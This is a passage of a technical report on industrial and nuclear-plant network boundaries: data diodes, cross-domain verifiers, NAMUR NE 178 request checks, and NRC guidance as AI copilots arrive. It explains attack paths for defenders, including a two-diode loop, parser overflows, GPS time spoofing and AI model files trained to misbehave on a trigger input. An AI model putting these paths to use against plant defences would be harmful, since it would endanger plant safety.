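Time is a special case because a plant can get it from a satellite receiver on the roof. Without correction, a computer clock that runs fast by 20 parts per million gains about 1.7 seconds a day, or more than ten minutes a year. The receiver is also an inward path, though a very narrow one, because a nearby transmitter can imitate the satellites. The plant can limit the damage by refusing large corrections. If the clocks accept at most 0.1 second of correction an hour, a false signal could shift them by only 2.4 seconds a day, and an engineer with a good watch would notice within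 a week or two.

An outside time server could also broadcast the time through an inward diode. The receiving computer couldn't measure the delay, because that requires a round trip, but on a short fibre the delay is small and nearly constant.

### Carrying files in by hand

The most common method is for a person to carry in a laptop or USB stick, which is conduit 8 in the example plant. For a new fault-detection model, the steps might be as follows.

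1. An engineer downloads the model on an office computer and computes its digest. The engineer compares this with a digest that the supplier has sent separately.
2. The engineer copies the file to a scanning station that runs several malware scanners.
3. The file waits in quarantine for a few days, in case newer signatures identify something.
4. A second person approves the transfer and copies the file to a stick that never leaves the plant.
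5. Staff compute the digest again inside, then run the model on a test computer with last month's data.
6. If the results are good, they install the model and keep the old version.

Logiq, a consultancy, lists similar controls, including file-type restrictions, manual inspection and testing in a separate environment. It warns that, besides carrying malware, a file can exploit a flaw in the program that opens it or depend on software that the protected network doesn't allow. For New Zealand's classified government systems, GCSB (2025) allows only a strictly limited list of "trusted sources" to approve transfers. A plant could apply the same rule to step 4 at almost no cost.

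Scanners are good at finding known malware in ordinary files but are much less useful on an AI model, which consists mostly of billions of numbers that look random. The file format deserves more attention. Some common model formats can contain code that runs when software loads the file, and plants should refuse these in favor of formats that hold only numbers and their dimensions. Even a file of pure numbers can contain a model that someone trained to misbehave on a certain input, and a test on last month's data would find this only if the data included that input.

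The person carrying the USB stick also adds a delay and may notice something odd. This protection weakens if the same person does the job every week and has never found anything.

### A second diode pointing inward

A plant that imports signatures every day can automate the transfer by installing another diode, with the transmitter outside and the receiver inside. Staff place a file on the outside computer, the file crosses the diode, and software inside checks it and puts it where the plant's machines can fetch it.

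Inward diodes suit defence networks, where the main concern is data getting out, but in a plant the concern is mostly what gets in. An inward diode prevents an intruder from getting an answer over that link, but it still lets malicious files through.

NCSC considers inward diodes useful for data that is hard to inspect, such as logs and network captures sent to an isolated security monitoring system. If an intruder used a malicious log to take over such a system, they could not get stolen data out, and they could do little damage because the system controls no equipment. The example plant's operations zone, however, has a workstation that can reprogram a furnace.

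The outward diode on conduit 3 makes things worse, because the two diodes together form a loop:

1. An intruder on the outside computer sends in a file with a deliberate error in its layout.
2. The program inside that reads the file has a flaw, and the error lets the intruder's code run.
3. The code looks around the operations zone and writes what it finds into a log or an unused tag.
4. The outward gateway copies the log or tag to the replica, as it should.
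5. The intruder reads it there and sends in the next file.

Both diodes have worked perfectly, and the intruder has a two-way connection to the operations zone.

### Why NCSC calls it an anti-pattern

NCSC, CISA and ASD's ACSC use the term for a pair of diodes that supports two-way communication, such as an API (an interface programs use to send requests and get answers), with software on the trusted side that processes the untrusted content and coordinates the two flows.

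A copilot is an obvious reason to install two diodes facing opposite ways. An engineer's question about a damper could go in through one, software inside could run it against the original historian, and the answer could come out through the other. This would answer questions that the replica can't. But the link would be an ordinary two-way connection whose security depends entirely on the software that reads the questions, even though a salesperson could truthfully call it "protected by data diodes". That software may be the work of one contractor, whereas a firewall has a manufacturer with many customers finding its flaws.

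The difficulty is parsing, the step in which a program works out the structure of the data it has received. A message may begin with a field that gives the length of a tag name as 40 bytes. If 400 bytes follow and the program copies them all into a space meant for 40, the extra bytes can overwrite other parts of its memory, and a skilled attacker can choose them so that the program runs the attacker's instructions. Programs that read complicated formats such as PDF have a long history of such flaws. Software on the trusted side that "makes the content safe" has to parse it first, so an attack can succeed before the cleaning begins.

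A plant that sends historian data out and brings signature files in does not fit the description exactly, because nothing coordinates the two flows. The loop above would still work if the computer that receives the files could reach the one that feeds the outward gateway. The plant should put the two computers in separate zones and make sure that neither can send anything to the other.

### A gateway that changes direction

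A third option uses one gateway whose direction the plant can switch, though signals can never travel both ways at once. It points outward nearly all the time, turns inward briefly to let files in, then turns back. Waterfall Security's *How to Apply the NCSC/CISA 2026 Guidance* promotes a product of this kind, called FLIP.

If the example plant's gateway reverses to carry data into the plant from 02:00 to 02:10 each night, the replica misses 600,000 values at 1,000 values a second. The inside agent can resend them in 30 seconds at 20,000 values a second. At the 620 megabits a second that Story and den Besten measured, a 50-megabyte signature file crosses in under a second. A 70-gigabyte language model would take 15 minutes, which is too long for the window.

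The switch slows down an intruder who uses the loop. With two separate diodes, the intruder might send a file and get an answer in a few seconds, but one switched gateway allows only one exchange a night. An attack that needs 50 exchanges then takes 50 days, during which someone may notice. The delay doesn't help against an attack that needs only one file, and it helps less against an AI agent that can adapt to what it finds without asking for instructions.

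The buyer's most important question is what makes the gateway reverse direction. The safest trigger is a person with a key at the cabinet. A timer inside the gateway is also reasonable if nobody can reset it from outside. If a command over the business network can reverse the gateway, an intruder on that network can reverse it too, and the plant no longer has a physical limit on that link. In each case, the accurate description of the link changes from "cannot carry anything in" to "cannot carry anything in except at certain times".

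### Cross-domain solutions and checks in hardware

The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes cross-domain solutions as technologies for sharing information securely between networks that are physically, logically and administratively separate. In such a system, the link takes a file's content apart and checks it in transit. For imports, NCSC expects at minimum that hardware verifies the structure of untrusted content before software on the trusted side handles it.

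Everfox's *Implementing the UK National Cyber Security Centre Principles for Cross Domain Solutions* (2024), a vendor brochure, shows how this works in one product. The product has two servers with a hardware verifier between them. The server on the less trusted side receives the file and ends the network connection. It extracts the useful information, writes it in a simple format, and discards any embedded item that it can't extract. The verifier, whose logic runs on a reprogrammable chip, checks that every piece of data has the correct structure and drops the whole stream if any piece doesn't. The server on the trusted side then builds a new file from the verified data.

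An intruder who takes over the first server can still send only data that the verifier accepts, so the program on the trusted side never parses a malformed file. The verifier checks the data against fixed rules in hardware circuits and runs no software that bad data could take over. A mistake in the rules could still let harmful data through.

Everfox's verifier contains two independent one-way paths on separate boards, so it is also a one-way link in each direction. Unlike the anti-pattern, it checks untrusted content before that content reaches the trusted software. However, its rules can be changed, only with physical access in the first version and through a cryptographically protected management interface in the second. A plant that wants to rely on hardware would be better off with the first version, despite the inconvenience.

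A set point shows how strong such a check can be. Suppose the example plant lets optimisation software on the outside request changes to four furnace temperatures. Each message contains only a tag number from 1 to 4 and a value from 350.0 to 370.0 °C in steps of 0.1. Each tag has 201 possible values, so there are 804 possible messages. Even an intruder who controls every computer outside can send only those 804 messages, and engineers can check all of them in advance to confirm that none is dangerous on its own. This is a much stronger guarantee than antivirus scanning gives, but it depends on keeping the message tiny, so adding a free-text comment field would destroy it.

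The check is weaker against sequences of messages. Some of the 201⁴ (about 1.6 billion) combinations of the four temperatures may be unsafe in a plant that is starting up or short of cooling water, and checking a message's structure cannot detect this.

Cross-domain solutions also suit some imports better than others. A document is still readable without its macros, but rebuilding a patch would break its code and invalidate its signature. A verifier could check that an AI model file contains exactly the stated quantity of numbers and nothing else. That protects the program that loads the file, but it doesn't show whether the model works well. Patches and models therefore still need signatures and tests.

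NCSC's *Cross domain approach and architecture* (2026) defines cross domain as an approach to the risks in particular data flows, and discourages buyers from treating it as a box to install between two networks. The approach is meant for organisations that expect attackers who can find or buy unknown flaws and chain several attacks together. According to Digital Watch's *NCSC publishes new cross-domain architecture guidance*, the new guidance describes a pipeline of functions that each add confidence in the data. It largely replaces the older principles for new systems, and NCSC is phasing out its earlier patterns for importing and exporting data. Everfox's brochure follows the older principles, so a plant buying now should ask suppliers how their products fit the newer guidance.

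### NAMUR Open Architecture

The chemical industry's design for letting outside software advise a plant is NAMUR Open Architecture (NOA), named after NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industries. It leaves the existing control system unchanged and adds a separate monitoring channel beside it, so a plant can try new software without modifying its controllers each time.

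NOA divides the plant's computers into three areas. Core process control is the existing control system. Plant-specific monitoring and optimisation belongs to the plant's owner and works as a DMZ, and central monitoring and optimisation may be elsewhere, such as in a cloud. A security gateway carries data out of core process control. According to NAMUR's *NE 177 is newly published* (2021), this flow is one-way, with no feedback path. NE 177, the recommendation that covers the gateway, sets two protection profiles, BASIC and EXTENDED, which correspond to different security levels in IEC 62443-3-3.

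Yokogawa's *Verification of Request* describes three demonstration systems that worked this way. One diagnosed a flow meter. Another continuously assessed the condition of a self-cleaning pH sensor, so the sensor no longer needed maintenance at set intervals. Data left the control system through a diode, and the results appeared in an app and as guidance for the operators, who then decided what to do.

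To let software request changes directly, NAMUR published a further recommendation, NE 178, on "verification of request". The request does not travel back through the monitoring channel. It takes a separate route with its own checks. Pakala and Diedrich (2024), in *Modelling of NOA 178 Verification of Request concept*, built a prototype from the draft, using a water tank with an inlet valve and an outlet valve. The outside software may make only two requests, to open or to close the inlet valve. A request to close it goes through these steps:

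1. **Authentication and authorisation.** A first server confirms who sent the request.
2. **Verification.** The server applies rules set by the plant's owner, such as whether this sender may ask for this change.
3. **Mapping.** The server translates "close the valve that regulates the water flow into the tank" into a change to valve 0041. A second server, closer to the process, finds the matching variable in the control system. The sender doesn't need to know the valve's number or address.
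4. **Acceptance.** The second server checks that the plant is ready, for example that any staff who need to be present are there.
5. **Mapping verification.** It checks that the change makes sense now. In the prototype, the water has to be above the midpoint between the tank's minimum and maximum levels. If those were 20 and 100 litres, the server would reject the request at 55 litres and pass it on at 65.

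If a request contains several changes and one of them isn't possible, the server rejects them all. This partly solves the problem of the 1.6 billion combinations, because the server, unlike a verifier at the border, can check the four temperatures together and against the current state of the plant.

The first server also sends feedback to the requester. Valve World Expo's *Newly published NE178 NAMUR Open Architecture Verification of Request* explains that this feedback shows the status of the request without revealing how the plant works inside. But someone who sent the close request every few minutes and noted the refusals would still learn when the tank was less than half full.

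CISA and NAMUR disagree about human approval. CISA wants a human in the loop before an AI actively controls equipment, while Pakala and Diedrich report that NAMUR's NE 178 calls for automating the acceptance step without human intervention. NAMUR's position is reasonable for a request like closing a valve on a water tank, where the rules are simple and an operator would approve every request that passed them. It is harder to defend for a request to raise a furnace's temperature, because the owner probably can't list every condition under which that is dangerous.

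The prototype's checks all run in software, and the first server interprets a written description. By NCSC's standard, this has the weakness of the anti-pattern, because the outward channel and the request route together allow two-way communication and a program has to parse whatever comes in. The two approaches would work well together, however. Each request for the water tank needs only one bit, open or closed, so a hardware verifier in front of the first server could pass only that bit. The servers could then apply NE 178's checks to a message that can't contain an attack on their software.

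Few plants need that much machinery. The example plant could take its time from a satellite receiver and bring signatures, patches and retrained models in through conduit 8. An operator could type in each set point the copilot recommends. At one recommendation a day, that would take about a minute a day. If optimisation software recommended a change every ten minutes, operators would spend nearly two and a half hours a day typing, and the company would have a reason to pay for an automatic return path.

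## One-way boundaries at nuclear plants

The owner of a US nuclear power plant has less choice than the owner of the chemical plant, who chose a diode because a risk score was too high. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, has to approve each plant's plan for protecting its computers. Since 2010, NRC guidance has described one-way links between a plant's most important systems and everything else. The guidance is close to a one-way rule, but it is not binding, and the NRC is now revising it.

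### The rule, the guide and the industry template

After the attacks of September 2001, the NRC ordered plant owners to deal with certain weaknesses in their computer networks, such as modems that outsiders could dial into. In 2009, it issued a general federal regulation, 10 CFR 73.54. According to the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2026), every company licensed to run a power reactor must have an NRC-approved cyber security plan.

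The plan has to give "high assurance" that an attack will not disable the plant's digital systems for safety, security and emergency preparedness. The Commission treats "high assurance" as equivalent to "reasonable assurance". The plan must cover attacks up to the "design-basis threat", the strongest attacker that the NRC tells plants to prepare for. The rule also requires layers of defence, so that a plant can detect an attack and recover from it. It does not prescribe network levels, firewalls or diodes.

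Those details are in Regulatory Guide 5.71, which the NRC issued in January 2010 and revised in February 2023. Gavrilas told the commissioners in *Response to SRM-CTH210414-NSIR, Issuance of Regulatory Guide 5.71, Revision 1* that the revision partly answered a letter from the chairman of the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safeguards. The NRC's *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2023), the notice that issued the revision, also mentions lessons from inspections and from attacks in the United States and abroad.

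*Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2022), the NRC's draft of the revision, explains that the agency's guides are not regulations and that "compliance with them is not required". An owner may use another method if the NRC accepts the reasoning for it. But the rule requires the owner to carry out the approved plan, so an owner who writes a diode into the plan must keep it or go through the formal process for changing the plan.

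According to the Inspector General, owners usually started from the NRC's guide and NEI 08-09, a template written by the Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association. The template's fifth revision, NEI's *Cyber Security Plan for Nuclear Power Reactors* (2010), was almost identical to the third, but without the markings that restricted who could read it. The sixth followed in April 2010, and the NRC's recent drafts cite a seventh. NEI's *Cybersecurity for Nuclear Power Plants* stresses that the industry had its own programme before the NRC made its rule. The NRC confirms this, since its staff accepted an earlier NEI document as an interim approach in 2005.

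### Which devices the rule covers

A typical nuclear plant has hundreds of systems, and the owner has to find the "critical digital assets" in them, the devices whose compromise could harm safety, security or emergency preparedness. As in the initial assessment under IEC 62443, the owner ignores existing protections at this stage and considers the worst case.

A device counts if it performs one of these functions, supports a system that does, could harm such a system, or protects one from attack. It also counts if it provides a path to a critical system. In 2010, the Commission added equipment on the conventional side of the plant, such as the turbine and its water supply, if it can affect the nuclear reaction and cause an unplanned shutdown. The table applies these criteria to a hypothetical plant.

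| Device | Critical digital asset? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Computer that shuts down the reactor | Yes | It performs a safety function |
| Controller of a pump that feeds water to the steam generators | Yes | A fault could cause an unplanned shutdown |
| Gateway that isolates the safety systems | Yes | It protects critical systems from attack |
| Laptop that engineers use to reprogram controllers | Yes, or the owner can treat it as a portable device | It provides a path to critical systems |
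| Copilot that reads a replica historian in the office | Probably not | It has no path to critical systems and performs none of the functions |

NEI wrote its own guide to identifying these assets, and the NRC accepted it in 2012 with two exceptions. The guide wrongly left out the computers of the plant's security programme, and some of its wording could have excluded test and maintenance equipment, such as laptops.

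The copilot's status depends on how people use it. If staff relied on its answers to decide whether a safety pump was fit for service, the owner would have to ask whether a compromised copilot could harm the pump's function, even if the copilot had no network connection. The NRC also counts indirect connections, including data that people carry by hand between devices and the connections of assets behind a one-way device. It expects owners to protect a standalone system as carefully as a connected one.

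Owners have to check the wiring as well as the drawings. The NRC describes "walkdowns", in which staff start at the device and trace each communication line to its end, looking for undocumented connections. A walkdown should find a second cable that bypasses a diode, like the one on Story and den Besten's test bench.

### Five levels and two one-way steps

The NRC's example of an acceptable network has five nested security levels, numbered in the opposite direction to the Purdue model. Level 4 is the most protected level in the nuclear example, but it is the business network in the Purdue model.

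Nuclear level 4 holds the critical assets for safety and security, along with the equipment they depend on. Data may flow only one way, from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2. Assets used only for emergency preparedness are not listed for level 4, which makes sense because a plant in an emergency has to be able to receive calls as well as make them.

The 2010 guide and the draft revision differ in several ways that matter for a one-way link.

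| Point | NRC guide of 2010 | NRC draft of 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Data from level 4 to 3 and from 3 to 2 | One-way only | One-way only |
| A lower-level device opening a connection to a higher level | Prohibited | Denied by default, with exceptions that need a full justification and a risk analysis |
| Devices at the boundaries | Firewalls and diodes, among others | The same, but hardware is the preferred way to enforce one-way flow |
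| Cutting a critical asset off from all digital communication | Preferred whenever feasible | One way to meet many of the requirements |

The revision therefore strengthened the advice on hardware but weakened the ban on inward connections. An optical diode cannot pass inward traffic, so an exception to the ban requires building another link. If the boundary is a firewall, an exception is a new rule, and any later mistake in that rule could open a way in.

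"Preferred" also leaves room for argument about which devices are acceptable. The NRC's example is a link without software that has a transmitter at the more secure level and a receiver at the less secure one. An optical diode fits that description. The reprogrammable chip that Dahlstrom and Taylor describe does not, because it has two-way ports on both sides. An owner could still argue that the chip offers equal protection. An outbound-only TCP connection is harder to defend as one-way flow, since replies come back through it.

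Owners have not always used two diodes. Plans based on the NEI template commonly put a diode or an air gap between levels 3 and 2, and a firewall with intrusion detection between levels 4 and 3. An intruder in the business network still meets a physical barrier, but an AI server on level 3 would be on the same side of that barrier as the safety systems, with only a firewall between them. An owner who wants to put analytics on level 3 should check whether the plant has a diode or a firewall between levels 4 and 3.

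The NRC states that a diode alone does not satisfy the rule, because other paths go around it, including suppliers, portable media, wireless links and people on site. It also wants controls that would detect an altered device and restore it before harm occurs. Equipment behind a diode still needs software updates, and the draft asks owners to make sure that each update contains no known malware and that nobody has altered it in transit.

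### From a reactor sensor to an engineer's screen

A sensor measures the temperature of the water leaving a reactor. An engineer in the site office uses an analytics program to look for slow changes in that temperature. At a hypothetical plant that strictly follows the NRC's example, the readings would take the route below.

| Where the reading is | Nuclear level | Boundary it crosses next |
|---|---|---|
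| Sensor and reactor protection system | 4 | Isolation device between safety and non-safety equipment |
| Plant process computer | 4 | First diode |
| Data network with the plant historian | 3 | Second diode |
| Site office network with a replica historian and the analytics program | 2 | Firewall |
| Company network with a monitoring centre for several plants | 1 | Firewall |
| Internet, including a supplier's cloud | 0 | None |

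The engineer's query stops at the replica on level 2. With the same delays as in the furnace example, the second diode and its copy add about 7 seconds, so the reading could be about 21 seconds old instead of 14. The extra delay wouldn't matter to someone looking for slow changes.

Two one-way steps make it harder to deliver complete data. A tag has to be on both export lists to reach the engineer. A heartbeat counter has to start on level 4, because one that starts on level 3 would keep running after the first diode had failed. The level 3 historian can refill a gap caused by the second diode without anyone touching level 4, but someone has to resend data from the process computer to fill a gap caused by the first diode, and that computer may store much less history.

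### Links between safety and non-safety systems

The first boundary in the table comes from older rules that address faults rather than attacks. General Design Criterion 24, in Appendix A to 10 CFR Part 50, limits the connections between the protection system, which shuts the reactor down, and the control systems, which run it day to day. A failure in the control systems must leave a working protection system.

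A protection system usually has several independent channels, often four, each with its own sensors. If two of the four detect a dangerous condition, the reactor shuts down. NRC staff guidance from 2009 on digital communication in such systems advises that a channel should not depend on anything outside its own division to perform its safety function. It should also not accept messages from outside unless they support that function, as the votes exchanged between channels do. A separate processor should handle the messages so that a flood of bad data can't delay the shutdown calculation.

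These rules often lead to one-way links, but not every isolation device is a data diode. Isolation devices are meant to stop electrical faults, such as short circuits, from spreading into the safety system. An optical isolator does this well but can still carry messages in both directions. An owner who wants to count an isolator as the one-way boundary has to show that it also has no return path.

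Cyber security measures can threaten safety. The NRC tells owners to find an alternative to any control that would slow a safety system's response or make the system undesirably complex. When an owner builds security features into a safety system, the agency reviews them only to check that they do not reduce its reliability. It also advises designers of digital safety systems to include security from the start of development. A diode on the outgoing side is easy to accept under these rules because the signal that shuts down the reactor never passes through it.

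### What AI reads at nuclear plants

The best-known AI deployment at a US nuclear plant needs no process data. In November 2024, Pacific Gas and Electric announced that it was installing Neutron Enterprise, a generative AI tool from the start-up Atomic Canyon, at its Diablo Canyon plant in California. The tool searches the plant's technical documents and regulatory records. Another US plant has evaluated an AI tool for automating office work while planning to replace its old analogue controls. Both tools work with text, which can stay in the business network.

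Other projects read measurements. Idaho National Laboratory worked with the owner of the Salem plant in New Jersey on models that detect faults in the system pumping river water through the plant's condensers. The models use maintenance records and readings such as motor and water temperatures. The system is on the conventional side and the models work from recorded data, so a replica historian suits them.

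Remote monitoring of operating reactors predates both kinds of project. Plants already send data from the process computer to specialists elsewhere, who look for early signs of failing equipment. This requires no message back into level 4 or level 3. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has published a technical report on the subject, *Considerations for Deploying Artificial Intelligence Applications in the Nuclear Power Industry*.

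A one-way boundary has therefore done little to limit these uses so far. That could change if owners want AI to adjust equipment or query data that nobody exported. The boundary also doesn't stop errors that people carry across it. If Diablo Canyon's tool retrieves a wrong value from a document, that value can enter a work order, and a technician can then apply it to the equipment.

### The newer route

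Regulatory Guide 5.71 is written for large water-cooled reactors like those already in the United States. Many newer designs are smaller, use other coolants and can shed heat without pumps. The NRC published separate licensing rules for such designs, 10 CFR Part 53, on 30 March 2026. The rules also add a cyber security section, 10 CFR 73.110, which has its own guide, Regulatory Guide 5.96.

Under the new section, the owner must show reasonable assurance that a cyberattack cannot cause either of two outcomes. One is a release of radioactive material that would expose people off the site to more than the limits used in reactor design, such as 25 rem (0.25 sievert) over any two hours at the site boundary. The other is the disabling of digital systems the plant needs for physical security, such as cameras and locks.

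The NRC guide sets out three analyses for showing this. Its proposed revision, *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026), describes them as follows.

1. **Facility level.** The owner checks whether the plant's design and its guards and fences would already prevent the two outcomes. If so, no further analysis is necessary.
2. **Function level.** If not, the owner works out which paths an attacker could use to disable important functions, and removes or controls those paths with passive measures. The guide's examples are a ban on wireless devices and the installation of a data diode.
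3. **System level.** For any scenario that remains, the owner writes out the attack step by step and adds active measures, such as monitoring software and staff who respond to alarms.

Suppose the engineers of a small reactor cooled by natural circulation calculate that an attacker controlling every computer on site could cause a dose of at most 2 rem at the boundary. If the physical security systems also pass, the owner can stop after the facility-level analysis. The cyber security plan then only has to document that analysis, and the owner has no reason under the NRC's guide to install a diode.

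Suppose the worst dose from a larger reactor is 60 rem, and an attacker can cause it only by both raising the reactor's power and blocking the shutdown. At the function level, the owner installs a diode, which removes the network path from outside, and bans wireless devices. A maintenance laptop could still reach both the power control and shutdown systems, so the owner carries that scenario into the system-level analysis. The owner might then require a different laptop for each system, and software that raises an alarm when anyone changes a program.

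In this guide, the NRC treats data diodes as one of several ways to limit a zone's logical boundary, writing in the architecture section that such devices "may be used" for this purpose. The most critical systems should be in simple zones whose network does not extend beyond their physical boundary. The guide has no equivalent of the fixed rule that data may flow only outward from level 4 to level 3 and from level 3 to level 2, though owners may still borrow controls from Guide 5.71.

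Sandia National Laboratories (2026) describes a move from "asset-focused" security to security based on functions, and then to security that is part of the plant's design. Its *Design of Defensive Cybersecurity Architectures for Sodium Fast Reactors* (2026) applies the newer approach to reactors cooled by liquid sodium, placing systems in zones according to the importance of their functions. Designers can start assigning zones while the systems are still being designed, when a change costs little compared with adding a boundary later.

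The main argument for the newer route is that protection should match the harm an attack could do. Requiring two diodes at a reactor that cannot hurt anyone would add cost without improving safety. The argument against it is that it relies entirely on the first calculation. If the engineers overlooked a way for the small reactor to release 40 rem, the plant would have neither the diode nor the monitoring. That mistake would be much more serious than installing an unnecessary diode.

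The NRC partly guards against this. A mechanical safeguard such as a pressure relief valve can count as protection, but the agency notes that an attacker could tamper with the digital equipment that calibrates a non-digital device. Later changes to the plant also must not undermine the original analysis. If the owner of the small reactor later let an AI optimiser adjust the controls, it would have to check whether 2 rem was still the worst case.

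### What the June 2026 proposal would change

In May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the NRC to revise its regulations and cut "unnecessary burdens" in its security requirements. On 23 June 2026, the NRC proposed many changes, ranging from drug testing to spent fuel storage, along with new draft guides.

The most important change for one-way links is that owners of existing kinds of reactor could choose the newer route. The current Guide 5.96 is for plants licensed under Part 53. The NRC draft extends it to plants licensed under Parts 50 and 52, which include all the large reactors now operating in the United States. An owner who followed 73.110 instead of 73.54 would have to show that the two outcomes could not occur, instead of protecting every critical digital asset. A diode would then be one of many options at plants where the guidance has described one-way flow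 for 16 years.

The draft, DG-5103, also adds a paragraph about AI that is not in the March 2026 guide. If a plant's network design supports AI, remote operation or autonomous operation, the owner has to confirm by both the function-level and the system-level analysis that the design is sufficient. Read literally, this means the owner of the small reactor in the example could not stop at the first step if the reactor used AI. It is less clear whether the paragraph covers a copilot that only reads exported data on the office network. An owner could reasonably argue that it does not, because the defensive network supports that copilot only by sending the data out.

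The NRC also proposed a second revision of Guide 5.71, which the agency's *Draft Regulatory Guides* (2026) lists as DG-5085. It remains the guide for owners who stay with 73.54. Its provisions on one-way flow between levels 4, 3 and 2, and on exceptions for inward connections, would affect the design of a link more than anything in the proposed rule itself.

The NRC (2026) estimates that all the changes together would save the industry and the agency between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate, or about $45 million to $52 million a year. Spread over roughly 95 operating reactors, that would be about half a million dollars per reactor per year, though other licensees would share the savings. The estimate covers drug testing, guards and reporting as well as cyber security, so it doesn't show how much an owner might save by leaving out a diode.

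The NRC (2026) announced that the proposal would replace "decades-old prescriptive requirements" with a modern, performance-based framework. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group that often criticises the nuclear industry, objected the same day. Its *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) argues that the plan would let owners "dramatically weaken" their protection against terrorists and is clearly meant to save them money.

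The critics' worry applies only partly to network boundaries. The cyber security rule was already performance-based, and the one-way flows were always guidance. Existing plants have also already bought and installed their diodes. An owner who wanted to remove one would have to analyse the consequences and, under the present rules, get the NRC's approval if the change made the cyber security plan less effective. Few owners would do this to save a gateway's running costs.

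The effect could be larger at a plant whose owner wants something a diode prevents, such as AI that adjusts the turbine from a company control centre. Under Guide 5.71, the owner would have to justify an exception to a one-way design. Under 73.110, the owner could start by asking whether the connection could lead to a release or disable the plant's security, which a turbine connection might well not do.

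Comments on the proposal closed on 27 July 2026. The executive order called for final rules within 18 months, by late November 2026. Nuclear News' *NRC proposes security regulation changes* (2026) remarked in June that the NRC was issuing rules and proposals so quickly that they were hard to track. Anyone ordering equipment for a US plant should check the Federal Register for a final version, since the NRC may have changed the June text in response to comments.

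### Operating a reactor from elsewhere

Companies that plan to sell many small reactors want one centre to look after several of them, because a full control room crew at each site would cost too much. A one-way boundary allows the centre to monitor the reactors but not control them, because a diode that sends out readings of a reactor's power also blocks commands to change it.

In a presentation on future inspections, NRC staff warned that remote access and autonomous operation "could jeopardize the current perimeter-based cybersecurity architecture". They discussed "zero trust" as an alternative, in which the system checks the identity and permissions behind every request, wherever on the network it comes from. This can limit what an attacker does with a stolen password. But the software that checks the requests has to receive them first, so it is exposed to attackers just as a firewall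 is.

Under Guide 5.96, the NRC allows remote access and control only if the connection gives an attacker no path for any stage of a scenario that leads to either of the two outcomes. For a two-way link to the reactor's controls, the owner could meet this condition in three ways.

The first is to make the reactor so safe that no command could cause harm. The small reactor with a worst-case dose of 2 rem meets this standard and could in principle accept commands over an ordinary encrypted link, though the company would still risk losing the use of its reactor to an intruder.

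A more cautious design limits the commands. Suppose the link can carry only "hold power", "reduce power" and "shut down", and a hardware verifier like the one in a cross-domain solution rejects everything else. The worst an intruder at the centre could do is keep the reactor off. For a 50-megawatt reactor selling power at $60 a megawatt-hour, that would cost $72,000 a day. The NRC's definitions offer some support for this design. Under 73.54, the agency does not regard a compromise as an "adverse impact" if it only makes a safety system act as it should and does not lead to sabotage. But equipment that can cause an unplanned shutdown may still be a critical digital asset, so the owner would have to protect the link itself.

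That design is too limited for a company that wants to raise the reactor's output when electricity prices rise. The company could allow increases up to a fixed limit and keep the protection system on site behind an outward-only diode. A bad command could then reach the control system but not the protection system, which shuts the reactor down when the command goes too far. This is probably the most promising compromise, since it allows a return path only where another system can correct the damage.

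The last option is to let the reactor run itself. If all the equipment for autonomous operation is on site, the plant can keep a one-way boundary and send out only its measurements. The centre could monitor these and send a crew if something went wrong, but the crew might take hours to arrive, and the plant would have to reach a safe state without them. The control software would also be inside the boundary, so every update to it would have to be brought in from outside.

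### IAEA guidance

The IAEA advises governments and plant owners, but its guides bind a plant only if the national regulator adopts them. Its 2011 guide, *Computer Security at Nuclear Facilities*, included an example with five levels, numbered in the opposite order to the NRC's, so Level 1 is the strictest and holds the protection system.

The example sets more precise rules on return paths than the NRC does. At level 1, nothing may come in from a less secure level, not even an acknowledgement. This rules out TCP, but an optical diode meets the standard. At level 2, which covers the systems that control the plant, data also flows outward only, but the network may accept the acknowledgements that TCP needs, so an outbound-only TCP connection could comply.

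The IAEA replaced that guide with a new one in September 2021. When the NRC wrote Guide 5.96, it adapted its definitions of security levels and zones from the newer guide. Each function has a security level based on how much protection it needs, and each zone groups systems that share a level. A US owner who follows Guide 5.96 therefore uses concepts similar to those at plants elsewhere that follow the IAEA.

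## What a one-way boundary does not protect against

A one-way boundary guarantees that no signal returns through one particular link. Commands can still reach the controllers by other routes, and a diode doesn't keep the outgoing data secret or ensure that it is accurate.

### The exact guarantee

Waterfall Security's *WF-600 Waterfall-Security Unidirectional Security Gateway Security Target* (2024) gives the gateway a single security objective, that information flows only from the sending network to the receiving one. In a security target, a manufacturer tells a Common Criteria laboratory what its product should do and under what conditions. Waterfall lists three assumptions about the site, and the owner is responsible for all of them.

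| Assumption | Example of what would break it |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised people cannot get to the gateway or its fibre | An unlocked cabinet in a shared equipment room |
| People with access will not try to defeat the gateway | An employee who joins the two sides with a cable |
| Information can flow between the two networks only through the gateway | A supplier's remote connection |

Few working plants strictly meet the last assumption. The example chemical plant brings in patches and signatures on USB sticks.

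### Connections that bypass the diode

In January 2003, a worm (malware that spreads by itself) infected computers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio. According to an information notice from the NRC (2003), the owner's corporate firewall blocked the kind of traffic the worm used. But a consultant who supplied software to the company had a separate data line that joined the corporate network behind the firewall. The worm came in over that line from the consultant's infected server and spread to the plant network. Operators lost the display of key safety readings for 4 hours 50 minutes and the plant process computer for 6 hours 9 minutes. The control and protection functions kept working.

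The NRC had warned owners about such connections in February 2002. The company's IT staff dealt with the warning but didn't tell the plant's computer engineers what they had done.

At Davis-Besse, replacing the corporate firewall with a diode would not have kept the worm out, because the worm came in over a line that bypassed the firewall. A diode between the corporate and plant networks would have stopped it from reaching the plant network. Davis-Besse had no firewall between those two networks until after the incident.

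**Remote access.** Plants also open connections on purpose, so that suppliers and their own staff can work on equipment from elsewhere. Dragos' *Launched*, which announces its 2026 review of industrial security, reports that 73% of all the incidents the company has responded to involved compromised credentials for a VPN or a jump host. A VPN is an encrypted connection over a shared network, and a jump host is an intermediate computer through which remote users log in. The figure covers only organisations that called Dragos after an incident, so it can't show how often remote access leads to one. In December 2015, intruders used stolen remote-access credentials to get into the control networks of three Ukrainian electricity distributors, where they opened circuit breakers and cut power to about 225,000 customers.

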